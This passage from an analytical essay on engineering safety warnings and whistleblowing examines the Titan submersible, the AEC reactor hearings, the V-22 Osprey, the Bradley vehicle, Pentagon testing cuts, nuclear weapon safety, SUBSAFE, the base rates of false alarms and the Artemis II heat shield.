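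The Coast Guard had jurisdiction over Titan but did not use it. Its rules required a certificate for any submersible carrying at least one paying passenger, and Titan belonged to Americans and made test dives in American waters. In 2017 a Coast Guard reservist who worked for OceanGate warned Rush that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal. The reservist testified that Rush said he would register Titan in the Bahamas, operate in international waters, and buy a congressman if the Coast Guard confronted him. OceanGate dropped the plan to register in the Bahamas after learning that it required approval from a classification society, a private body that checks vessels against published standards. The company never registered or certified Titan anywhere, and it called its passengers "mission specialists".

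It is less clear whether the Coast Guard could have judged the hull. It had no design standards for submersibles and nobody at headquarters responsible for them, and it would not certify a passenger submersible to go below 150 feet (46 metres). GeekWire reports that Rush publicly defended Titan as too innovative for the standard certification process. This was partly justified, since others in the industry told the investigators that the depth limit was holding back legitimate operators and might encourage other operators to ignore the rules. But classification societies did assess deep-diving craft, and Rush had used one for an earlier submersible.

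OceanGate did not have to report safety problems to anyone outside the company. When the first hull of its submersible, Titan, cracked in 2019, it told neither its customers nor any authority. It also fired its director of engineering, who had refused to approve the Titanic dives that year. In July 2022, people aboard Titan, which by then had a second hull, heard a loud bang near the end of dive 80. A contractor who raised this and other concerns was told she had a bad attitude, and OceanGate sent her home early. On 18 June 2023, on dive 88, the hull imploded, killing OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, and four others.

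In *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the implosion on OceanGate's inadequate engineering. It concluded that the hull had probably been damaged since dive 80 and that the company should have taken it out of service then. It also found that voluntary guidance and weak American regulations had contributed, and recommended binding rules. The Coast Guard's investigators called the deaths preventable and the handling of Lochridge's complaint a missed opportunity.

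Lochridge told the Coast Guard's hearing that an OSHA investigation might have prevented the deaths (Fortune, 2024). This is plausible but far from certain. He had inspected Titan's first hull, so nobody checking his list in 2018 would have found the damage that destroyed the second. An order to get Titan certified would have had more effect because it would have applied to both hulls. The investigators wrote only that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply or give up.

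OSHA now sends such complaints to a Coast Guard mailbox that duty staff monitor, which fixes the problem of the lost email. Separating the hazard from the employment dispute would also help, so that the warning remains active even if an engineer settles with her employer or gives up.

### Reprisals

OceanGate's lawsuit was unusually blunt. Managers at the AEC mostly moved people to other jobs. Rosen was moved in January 1972, just before the hearing, to an advisory post that kept him away from emergency cooling. Haire lost his post after testifying, though officials denied that this was a reprisal. The president of Haire's employer had warned staff that he could not guarantee their positions if their comments soured relations with the AEC. The director of the Oak Ridge laboratory could protect people who had fallen out of favour with Shaw only by transferring them to work that Shaw did not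 control.

Such moves are hard to challenge, because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a transfer. They also discourage other staff from objecting. The Coast Guard's investigators thought that Lochridge's dismissal had shown the remaining senior staff that opposing Rush was pointless. By the summer of 2023, the posts of the managers who had once persuaded Rush to stop and test were vacant.

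Legal protection mostly compensates people afterwards, and Lochridge's case shows that it offers little to someone who runs out of money or stamina first. The AEC hearing protected its witnesses in a different way. Lauben had to answer a direct question in public, and lying would have been worse than disagreeing with his chairman. He did not have to go to a newspaper or accuse anyone. A regulator that routinely interviews a company's engineers could protect them in the same way, since nobody would have to volunteer information. The law on whistleblowing at AI companies, discussed later, mostly protects people who come forward unasked.

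### What studies of fraud can tell us

Researchers have studied whistleblowing far more systematically in corporate fraud than in engineering. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who exposed each one.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
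| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6% |

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which is responsible for policing company reporting, came last of these. In a later version, Dyck and colleagues (2009) found that people were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or stood to receive a reward. Concern for reputation had little effect, except on journalists pursuing big cases. Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards for reporting fraud against the government encouraged detection without bringing more frivolous lawsuits.

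Many companies also run internal hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports that staff had made through such systems at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer serious lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. Stubben and Welch conclude that a large number of reports is a sign of managers trying to deal with problems early. A company can easily avoid getting reports by not telling staff that the hotline exists, yet an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which supplied the data and sells these systems, describes executives whose stated goal was to have no reports at all.

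The companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, so the result doesn't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may have both a busy hotline and fewer scandals. A hotline's effect also depends on what managers do with the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems in which the punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice.

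How far this applies to safety warnings depends on what is in dispute. Fraud usually involves a hidden fact, and once a clerk hands over the real accounts, an outsider can see that the published ones are false. Some safety disputes also involve a hidden fact. OceanGate hid a cracked hull, and Boeing's representatives knew of a simulator test that the FAA did not know about. In those cases an insider with documents is as valuable as in a fraud. But when Thiokol's engineers and managers argued about the cold, both sides had the same data. A journalist who received a leak that evening would have learned that two groups of rocket engineers disagreed, but would have had no way to judge which was right. Arguments over whether a new AI model is safe to release can involve either hidden facts or disagreement over shared data.

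Whistleblower rewards carry over less well from fraud to safety warnings. American rewards come out of the money the government recovers, and preventing an accident recovers no money. The fraud studies cover only frauds that someone eventually exposed, so they cannot show how many insiders tried to expose fraud and failed.

### What it costs to go outside

Specialists speak more freely when they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper. Some members of the AEC's expert committee on reactor safety, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), privately doubted the interim rules. In a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the committee insisted that the public should see its advice only as written reports agreed by all its members. This protected frank discussion within the committee, but it also hid the doubts of the three members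 who knew most about emergency cooling until Cherry got another witness to disclose them.

Leaks can do similar damage inside a company. If the drone company's director expects every worrying test result to reach a reporter, she may order fewer tests or stop inviting the engineer to meetings. Haire believed that the AEC censored his laboratory's reports largely to avoid answering questions from the public. That was a poor reason, but fear of publicity had made people less willing to write things down.

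The public may also be unable to judge what it hears. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists announced that a reactor accident could kill people up to 75 miles downwind, and two national television networks reported its findings that evening. The estimate was for an accident in which the cooling failed, much of the radioactive gas escaped and the weather was bad. Most experts thought such an accident very unlikely. Viewers heard how much harm it could do but not how probable it was, and they needed both to decide whether to wait. Still, the publicity helped to force a hearing at which people could argue about the probability under cross-examination. The AEC's advisers had been asking more quietly for better safety research since 1966 without getting it.

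A confidential report to a regulator with its own engineers avoids most of these problems and is the sensible first step for most specialists. Lochridge did something close to this. But if the agency doesn't act on a confidential warning, nobody outside it can tell.

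## Military programmes: command, secrecy and the acceptance of risk

David Lochridge could at least take his warning about the submersible Titan to agencies that had no stake in it. A military engineer who thinks an aircraft is unsafe usually works for the organisation that buys it, flies it, investigates its crashes and decides how much danger its crews should accept.

### Who can accept a risk

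Suppose an army buys the drone company's aircraft to carry supplies to soldiers at the front, and an army engineer finds that the batteries cut out in the cold. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires someone to rate the hazard by severity and likelihood. An official of sufficient rank must then accept any remaining risk.

| Rated risk | Who can accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, a senior civilian |
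| Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes, often a general or an admiral |
| Medium or low | The programme manager, often a colonel or a Navy captain |

For an aircraft, a fault that could kill the crew generally counts as at least serious if it is likely to do so at least once in a million flight hours, and as medium if it is rarer. A colonel can therefore accept the rarer fatal risks. A representative of the users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but the representative is usually another officer rather than someone on board, whereas NASA asks the crew or their spokespeople.

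The rule gives each risk an owner, which many civilian organisations fail to do, but that owner answers to superiors and seldom to a court. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the government for injuries arising from their service. In 1988 it also limited lawsuits against manufacturers whose equipment follows a government-approved design, provided they disclosed the dangers they knew about. The military doesn't face lawsuits like the one that exposed the defect in General Motors' ignition switch. It still bears a substantial share of the harm from a crash, because it loses trained people and expensive aircraft, and commanders care about their troops.

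Secrecy keeps most outside experts from seeing the evidence, and a specialist who gives it to a newspaper may go to prison. An enemy also makes delay more dangerous. If soldiers have to drive supplies along a mined road while the engineer tests batteries, some may die because of the delay. An arms race adds pressure to cut precautions for fear of losing, as in the race model described earlier. Commanders can exaggerate these dangers, and outsiders find it hard to check their claims.

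### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps has used it since 2007. In June 2025 the Marines had 348, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29, all managed by one joint programme office. Four accidents in 2022 and 2023 killed 20 people.

Two of those crashes involved known faults in the gears and clutches that drive the rotors. In one fault, a clutch slips and suddenly grips again, sending a surge of power through the system. The programme first saw this in 2010 and rated it serious. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service reporting on the Navy's review of the aircraft, engineers redesigned the clutch but didn't fully understand the failure. The fault killed five Marines in California in June 2022. The programme put no effective protection in place until 2023, when it limited how long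 the part could stay in service.

The other fault is a weak spot in a gear, caused by an impurity in the steel. AP's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* reports that the problem dated from 2006 but that the programme office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024. Four months earlier, a gearbox failure off Japan had killed eight people. The office had assessed gearbox risks before then, but Air Force investigators found that it had not passed on the results. Crews were therefore exposed for years to a risk that nobody of the required rank had formally accepted, and their service had no chance to change their training.

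Many other warnings were still unresolved. *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the programme had closed 45 risk assessments but had not fully responded to 34. Diana Moldafsky, a GAO director, told Congress in *Osprey Aircraft* (2026) that the programme had neither analysed nor responded to 19 of the 34 and was monitoring the other 15 for trends. Six of those 15 were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes. The remaining 28 assessments had a median age of about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for between six and 14 years.

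Some faults are hard to fix, so an old risk assessment doesn't prove neglect. Engineers estimated that making the V-22 Osprey's gears from purer steel would cut failures from impurities by 85%, which would still leave the risk rated serious. AP gives 2033 for completing the gear fix and 2034 for the clutch, while Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) gives 2034 for the gearbox fix.

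But the review by the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) also blamed funding priorities and a lack of urgency. Seven of the 12 worst accidents in four years had involved types of part failure the programme already knew about. Earlier reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had no means of tracking whether anyone carried out their recommendations.

Accepting risks one at a time also hides the total. The Osprey had 12 unresolved risks in the serious category, more than any other Navy aircraft. If each caused a disaster once in a million flight hours, the lowest rate for potentially fatal faults in that category, together they would cause one about every 83,000 hours. The actual record is better. In more than 600,000 flight hours, six of the 12 risks have occurred, in 74 incidents, three of them catastrophic. Still, NAVAIR did not regularly check whether the accumulated risk remained acceptable, so each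 decision to accept a risk could be reasonable while the aircraft as a whole became more dangerous than anyone had agreed to.

### Three services and one programme

Three services that share an aircraft should be able to split the cost of safety work such as a new gearbox, but each also has a reason to wait for the others. The Marines carry troops, the Air Force flies special operations and the Navy delivers people and cargo to aircraft carriers, so their priorities and tolerance for risk differ. Officials told GAO that the programme struggled to agree on who would fund safety work and to free aircraft for it from fleets of very different sizes.

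Nobody took responsibility for some warnings. Osprey units ranked inexperienced crews and overworked mechanics among their top safety issues. Each service manages its own personnel and training, so the programme office ruled these issues out of scope, but nobody then analysed the risk or planned a response. The services also held no joint conference on flying and emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025.

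Grounding the Osprey is difficult because the Marines depend on it. *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the aircraft provides three-quarters of their rotary-wing support and that they plan to fly it until 2055. In a programme office statement marking the final delivery, a general said that commanders now plan operations on the assumption that it will be available. The military grounded every Osprey for more than three months after the crash off Japan, so a strong enough warning could still stop the fleet, but it then returned the aircraft to service without a permanent fix.

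The Pentagon accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, but all five were still open in July 2026. In the programme's defence, the V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) reports 29 catastrophic risks eliminated and 176 safety-related hardware changes completed since 2006. NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the aircraft was airworthy under its current restrictions. The programme has acted on many objections, but these totals are little help in judging the hard ones that remain.

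### Is the Osprey unusually dangerous?

GAO found that serious Osprey accidents were 36% to 88% more frequent in 2023 and 2024, depending on the service, than their average for the previous eight years. It counted accidents that killed or badly injured someone, destroyed an aircraft or did at least $600,000 of damage. Robbin Laird, a defence commentator sympathetic to the Osprey, objects in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (Laird, 2025) that this method combines disasters with lesser accidents and draws attention to two bad years. He counts only the most serious class of accident from 2015 to 2024, and gives a rate of 2.56 per 100,000 flight hours for the Marine Osprey, compared with 2.67 for all Marine aircraft.

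Laird has a good case for the Marine version. Even on GAO's broader measure, it ranked among the ten worst of 21 aircraft types in nine of ten years, so it was usually in the worse half but not necessarily near the very worst. His case is weaker for the Air Force version, which had the highest rate of serious accidents among 37 aircraft types in five of nine years. That fleet is small, so a few accidents can change its rate a lot.

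Laird also argues that GAO left out the Osprey's purpose. A faster aircraft spends less time under fire and gets the wounded to hospital sooner, so it might save more lives in war than are lost in its accidents. A fair decision on whether to keep it would have to count those lives. This is a reason not to ground the Osprey, but it does not justify leaving a gear unfixed, and an average accident rate would not justify failing to tell crews about a known fault. Laird describes the clutch problem as effectively closed, although the Navy does not expect to finish the fix until 2034.

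### The Bradley

Most of the Osprey's faults emerged in service. In the 1980s the US Army argued with a Pentagon official over whether to look for a vehicle's weaknesses before buying thousands more.

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carried up to nine soldiers, along with cannon ammunition and anti-tank missiles. Its armour could stop heavy machine-gun bullets, but a larger weapon might set off the ammunition and kill everyone inside. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who worked on live-fire testing in the Defense Secretary's office, wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at fully loaded Bradleys. The Army preferred to combine more limited firings with computer models.

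GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that the Army had set conditions for its first tests that made the vehicle look less vulnerable, and had left expected casualties out of its report. Burton, the Pentagon official monitoring the tests, reported that the Army had aimed shots away from critical areas. He measured vulnerability by casualties per shot rather than damage to the vehicle. By his own account in *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), his superiors had tried to post him to Alaska, and he retired in 1986.

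The Army also had a reasonable argument for modelling. A vehicle can be hit from many angles by many weapons, and nobody can afford to destroy enough Bradleys to test every combination. GAO agreed that live firing needed modelling alongside it. *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (GAO, 1987) later reported that the next test plan included too few rounds from some likely weapons to give statistically significant results. But a model can predict only the dangers its builders have included, and *Live Fire Testing* (GAO, 1987) reported that the Pentagon had made little progress in validating its models.

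Production continued during the argument. A second GAO report, *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), describes how the Army started a second round of firings in March 1986 and then suspended it because of a disagreement with the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that about 5,000 of the planned 6,882 vehicles would have been bought by the time the tests ended in 1988.

Congress broke the deadlock by ordering live-fire and operational tests in its defence act for 1987, with emphasis on proposed improvements. Gebicke (1987), in *Army Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance*, told Congress that the Army had since decided to add heavier plates and armour that explodes outwards when hit, line the crew compartment to catch metal fragments, and move the ammunition to safer places inside. The changes would add 15,000 pounds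 (6.8 tonnes) to a 50,000-pound vehicle and $1.6 billion to the programme's lifetime cost. Burton's side had changed the decision, but thousands of Bradleys had already been built, and the Army now had to pay to refit many of them.

Congress also set general rules for testing weapons. In 1983, partly because rifles had jammed in Vietnam, it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. In 1987 it required realistic live-fire tests of major new vehicles and weapons before full production. The director must tell Congress whether a major system was tested adequately and whether it works in combat conditions. These laws make it harder to avoid testing and more embarrassing to ignore the results, but the director can't veto production, and the Secretary can still buy a weapon after a bad report.

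### What the 2025 cut did

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. It cited an unpublished internal review as having found redundant work not required by law, and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

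GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that some processes became simpler, but the office lost capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff said they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. Ending the contract also interrupted their access to test data for about two months.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 |
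| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Senior civilian deputy directors | Yes | None |

The office removed some programmes from the list because it had decided they no longer needed oversight. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that others had merged or been cancelled. The Army's new infantry rifle was one of the programmes that lost operational oversight, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, although rifle failures had helped lead to the office's creation.

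Losing the senior deputies also mattered because they had put the office on more equal standing with the military leaders of weapons programmes, according to GAO passages quoted in a letter from critics in Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). An admiral can more easily ignore a warning that a missile doesn't work when it comes from a junior analyst, even if it is just as accurate.

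The office still has its legal duties, and it delivered its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (DOT&E, 2026) in March. By the end of July it had removed all its annual reports from its public website. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026), an official explained that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The danger is real, because facts that look harmless separately can reveal a weakness when combined. But the law requires an unclassified version, and the old reports had been public for years, so removing them hinders American voters more than any foreign intelligence service that kept copies.

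Nobody has yet traced a defective weapon to the cuts, and the warnings about them come largely from staff who lost colleagues. But a weakness that testers miss may not appear until a war. NASA's safety offices before the Columbia accident are a discouraging precedent, because they too were formally independent but lacked the staff to challenge a programme's own analysis.

### Speed against error in the Pentagon's AI strategy

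On 9 January 2026 Hegseth set out a military AI strategy that makes speed the default. The Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend.

The memorandum turns this into procedure. It lists testing and certification, and contracting and hiring rules, among the possible "blockers" to faster use of AI. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement. The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and future contracts will depend on suppliers' ability to meet that deadline. Officials must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The unclassified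 text sets no measure of errors or near misses.

The case for speed has merit. Many of these tools will draft documents or search files, where a mistake does little harm and users can report it within days. If the department holds AI back out of caution, an enemy with better AI could kill soldiers who lack it. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports Hegseth's argument that taking more risk in acquisition reduces the risk in operations.

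Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the system. A wrong answer about travel expenses does little harm compared with one about which building to bomb, where the damage can't be undone. The memorandum covers both office tools and battle management, and it declares delay the greater risk for both before anyone has assessed either. A specialist who objects must therefore argue against a general rule as well as present her evidence. A 30-day target also gives her little time to test one model before another replaces it.

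Because the board can't waive statutes, the laws passed after the Bradley dispute should still protect some tests, but those laws apply most clearly to large, traditional programmes. Test staff told GAO that the services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on that route.

### Nuclear weapons in a fire

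A nuclear weapon must work whenever a president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico designs the weapons' electrical and safety systems, and in the early 1970s its engineers came to believe that older bombs might go off without such an order. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) tells the story from interviews and declassified documents, and treats the engineers as heroes.

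One reason for worry was a 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps towards detonation. A Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stopped the bomb from exploding. Sandia's Stan Spray then tested what happened to weapon parts in fires and crashes. He found that heat could char a circuit board until its insulation conducted electricity, so stray current might bypass a working safety switch.

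The engineers' remedy was to put the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier, with a switch that opened only for a signal so distinctive that an accident was very unlikely to produce it. They also added a part designed to fail early in a fire, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. Since 1968, the standard had required that an accident have less than one chance in a million of causing a nuclear explosion, and the new design gave engineers a way to show that a weapon met it.

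In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission at the prompting of Robert Peurifoy, head of weapon development. Fowler warned about older nuclear weapons carried on aircraft and urged the government to refit or retire them. Weapons with new safety devices entered service from 1977, but many older ones stayed on alert without them. The armed services preferred to spend on new weapons, and some officers feared that the devices would make a bomb less reliable. They could also point out that no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. In 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons burned on the ground in North Dakota for hours, while the wind kept the flames away from the weapons.

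Peurifoy kept pressing for another decade before the government acted in 1990. That May, *The Washington Post* reported the laboratories' concerns. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to investigate, and in June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took one worrying type of missile off the bombers on alert. Drell's panel, which had access to the secret evidence, reported in December that only about half the stockpile had modern safety devices and urged the government to make safety a higher priority. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert.

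Publicity and a panel with security clearances finally gave the engineers an audience outside the chain of command that could judge their case. But delay had also become easier to accept, because the Berlin Wall had fallen in November 1989 and a bomber without its missiles mattered less than it had in 1974. The two changes came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The new evidence in 1990 was not decisive, since the engineers' technical case had been strong for 16 years.

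### SUBSAFE

The US Navy built one of the strictest safety systems despite secrecy, rank and a powerful enemy. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The most widely accepted explanation is that a pipe joint burst in the engine room. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last overhaul, the shipyard checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were suspect, but the Navy limited its follow-up to keep the ship on schedule.

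Two months after the sinking, the Navy set up SUBSAFE. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that let it recover from flooding. For each part, the builder must produce records of materials, tests and inspections that somebody else can verify. An engineer's assurance that a weld is sound does not count. Those who say a submarine is safe must therefore prove it, and missing paperwork can keep the submarine in port.

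Three parties share responsibility for certifying a submarine. The programme manager controls money and schedule but can choose only among options that an independent technical authority, like the one the Columbia board wanted for NASA, has found acceptable. A separate safety and quality office audits the evidence. Any of the three can hold up certification, and the programme manager can't overrule the other two. The submarine must also keep its certification, so repairing a covered pipe requires new evidence. The attack submarine Boise lost its permission to dive in 2017 after waiting too long for an overhaul, and the Navy did not award the full contract for the work until 2024.

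Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost none that were certified under the SUBSAFE programme. The submarine Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard, but the Navy had postponed part of the safety work on it and never certified it. The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the programme contributed, because submarines, training and navigation all improved over the same period. The system also depends on honest records. A metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State falsified the results of strength tests on steel castings for submarines for decades before the company discovered it in 2017.

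SUBSAFE and the Osprey programme both belong to the Navy and face the same limits on lawsuits, so military command alone does not explain why SUBSAFE acted on warnings faster. Before a submarine dives, someone who is not responsible for its budget or schedule must agree that the safety evidence is complete, whereas an Osprey could keep flying while its risk assessments stayed open. A submarine programme is also easier to run strictly, because one service owns the boats and a single flooding accident can kill everyone aboard and destroy a ship that takes years to replace.

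## Warnings that were wrong or were reasonably overruled

The Navy created SUBSAFE because it lost the Thresher, and most of the other cases above also came to light because people died. Investigators read the memos, interviewed the engineers and usually found somebody who had objected. When managers overrule an objection and nothing goes wrong, nobody goes back to the memos. A manager at NASA or Boeing could fairly say that overruling specialists is part of the job, and that inquiries look only at the cases that ended badly.

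### What inquiries leave out

Part of this complaint is about selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases by how they ended and then drawing conclusions about what came before. The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contained only cases in which no one took preventive action after an early warning. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a later volume, reports that the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones.

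The complaint is also about hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to think it was more predictable than it was. An investigator who knows which part failed looks for memos about that part. Even a guarded memo can then read like a clear warning, although the manager received it among memos about parts that never failed.

Adding cases that ended harmlessly to a study corrects selection bias, but hindsight bias remains. Readers who know that a flight landed safely may well think the person who objected to it was a nuisance, just as the people who read about a fictional space mission gave its manager credit for a lucky outcome.

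### Acting on warnings that are usually wrong

Suppose 5% of launches are dangerous, meaning that they will end in an accident unless somebody intervenes. Specialists object to 80% of the dangerous launches and 20% of the safe ones. In 1,000 launches, that gives:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists object | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Nobody objects | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

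These specialists object to 23% of launches, and only 40 of their 230 objections, about 17%, are right. They are fairly good judges, but safe launches are so much more common than unsafe ones that even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct warnings.

If managers overrule every objection, there will be 50 accidents, and inquiries will find an ignored warning before 40 of them, or 80%. They would find the same percentage if the specialists also objected to 80% of the safe launches, in which case their warnings would contain no information. Nobody can tell from accidents alone how much attention warnings deserve, because that also depends on the 190 objections to safe launches, which inquiries don't examine.

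Acting on every objection can still be sensible. With the drone company's earlier figures, a delay is worthwhile whenever the risk of an accident is above 2%. An objection raises that risk from 5% to 17%, and the absence of one lowers it to 1.3%. Delaying all 230 launches that drew objections, at 10 each, would cost 2,300 and prevent half of the 40 accidents, saving 20 × 1,000 = 20,000. The policy would be a good one even though five out of six delays would turn out to have been unnecessary.

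If a delay costs 100 instead, the threshold rises to 20%. Delaying the 230 launches would then cost 23,000 to prevent the same 20,000 in harm, so a manager who knew nothing more would be right to overrule every objection. Forty accidents would still follow, each after a written objection that the manager had overruled.

But managers can usually know more than the 17% average, which combines strong and weak objections. Suppose 60 of the 230 objections come with test results, and 30 of those 60 are right. Delaying only those 60 launches would cost 6,000 and prevent harm of 15,000. The fact that most objections are wrong therefore doesn't justify overruling all of them unread.

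Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University tried to find out what distinguishes correct warnings. He examined 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971, a sample not limited to disasters, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agents or citizens' groups, while heavy publicity was unrelated to whether a warning was right. The sample is small, and a warning that has become a national controversy has already persuaded many people, so the share that were valid can't be applied to internal company memos. Judging warnings by their source would also have counted against Rachel Carson, who wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and citizen.

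### The Artemis II heat shield

In the dispute over NASA's Artemis II mission, critics objected publicly before the flight, NASA overruled them, and the crew came home safely.

The uncrewed Artemis I mission sent an Orion capsule around the Moon and back in late 2022. Blocks of Avcoat cover the capsule's base. This material should char and wear away evenly during re-entry, but charred pieces broke off in more than 100 places. The public first saw pictures of the damage in May 2024, in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). According to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*, the report warned that lost material could leave a crew without enough protection and that the debris could damage the parachutes.

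NASA announced the cause that December. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and then entered again for its final descent. Between the two entries, the Avcoat was hot enough to keep producing gas, but not hot enough to quickly form the porous char that normally lets the gas escape. Pressure built up until the material cracked. Ground tests before the flight had not revealed this because they used much stronger heating. The few areas of the shield that were porous from the start did not crack. NASA ran 121 tests after the flight, and an independent review team agreed with its explanation.

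The heat shield on Artemis II's capsule had no porous areas. *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026) reported that NASA had made the shield less permeable so that engineers could more easily test its bond to the capsule. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) reported that replacing the shield might delay the mission by a year or more. NASA kept it and shortened the skip during reentry, so that gas would have less time to build up. The new path ruled out about half of each launch window. NASA acted on its own engineers' findings by restricting how Orion could fly, but it rejected some outsiders' demand that nobody fly behind this shield.

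The most prominent of those outsiders was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, criticized the software NASA had used to assess the new path. The software estimated when cracks would start but not how they would grow, and NASA had calibrated it on flat samples 4 to 6 inches (10 to 15 cm) across, while the shield is curved and 16.5 feet (5 metres) wide. Camarda also cited a NASA chart showing that 40% to 45% of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip, before the skip. If so, a shorter skip would help little. He further objected that NASA had not first tried the new path without a crew.

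On 8 January 2026 NASA's new head, Jared Isaacman, held a three-hour meeting with engineers and outside critics. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that Isaacman said he had called the meeting to hear dissenting views, and that it had only increased his confidence. Camarda, however, wrote that Isaacman opened by declaring the decision final, and that Camarda was given one day to read the technical documents and no chance to present his case. When Camarda asked the engineers to show Isaacman a 2019 laboratory test in which Avcoat had already cracked and shed pieces, a senior official, Amit Kshatriya, replied, "Hindsight is 20/20."

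That defence was fair if the 2019 result had looked like one oddity among many, but Camarda thought that good researchers investigate oddities. An outsider would need all the test results from that period to decide between the two views, but Camarda said NASA had blacked out almost all of the independent team's report before releasing it.

Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who had served on the independent team, arrived at the meeting with serious doubts but left in favour of flying. He told Wattles that NASA's software had matched laboratory tests and correctly reproduced the conditions that led to cracking on Artemis I. NASA's worst-case analysis also reassured him, because it indicated that if a whole block of Avcoat came off, the structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive. Olivas agreed with Camarda that NASA lacked a complete physical account of the damage, but he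 was satisfied by the evidence that the crew would live through it, while Camarda wanted a model that could predict the failure before anyone flew.

Camarda called the test of the underlying structure a "Hail Mary." He also suggested that one member of the independent team, whom he did not name, had changed his mind after hearing too much from one side. Olivas told Krishna that NASA had let him go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests done, so Olivas, at least, had seen more than a slide presentation.

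Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April. NASA (2026) soon reported that the heat shield had lost much less material than on Artemis I. In October it reported nine spots of damage, compared with 103 on the earlier flight.

### What the safe landing proves

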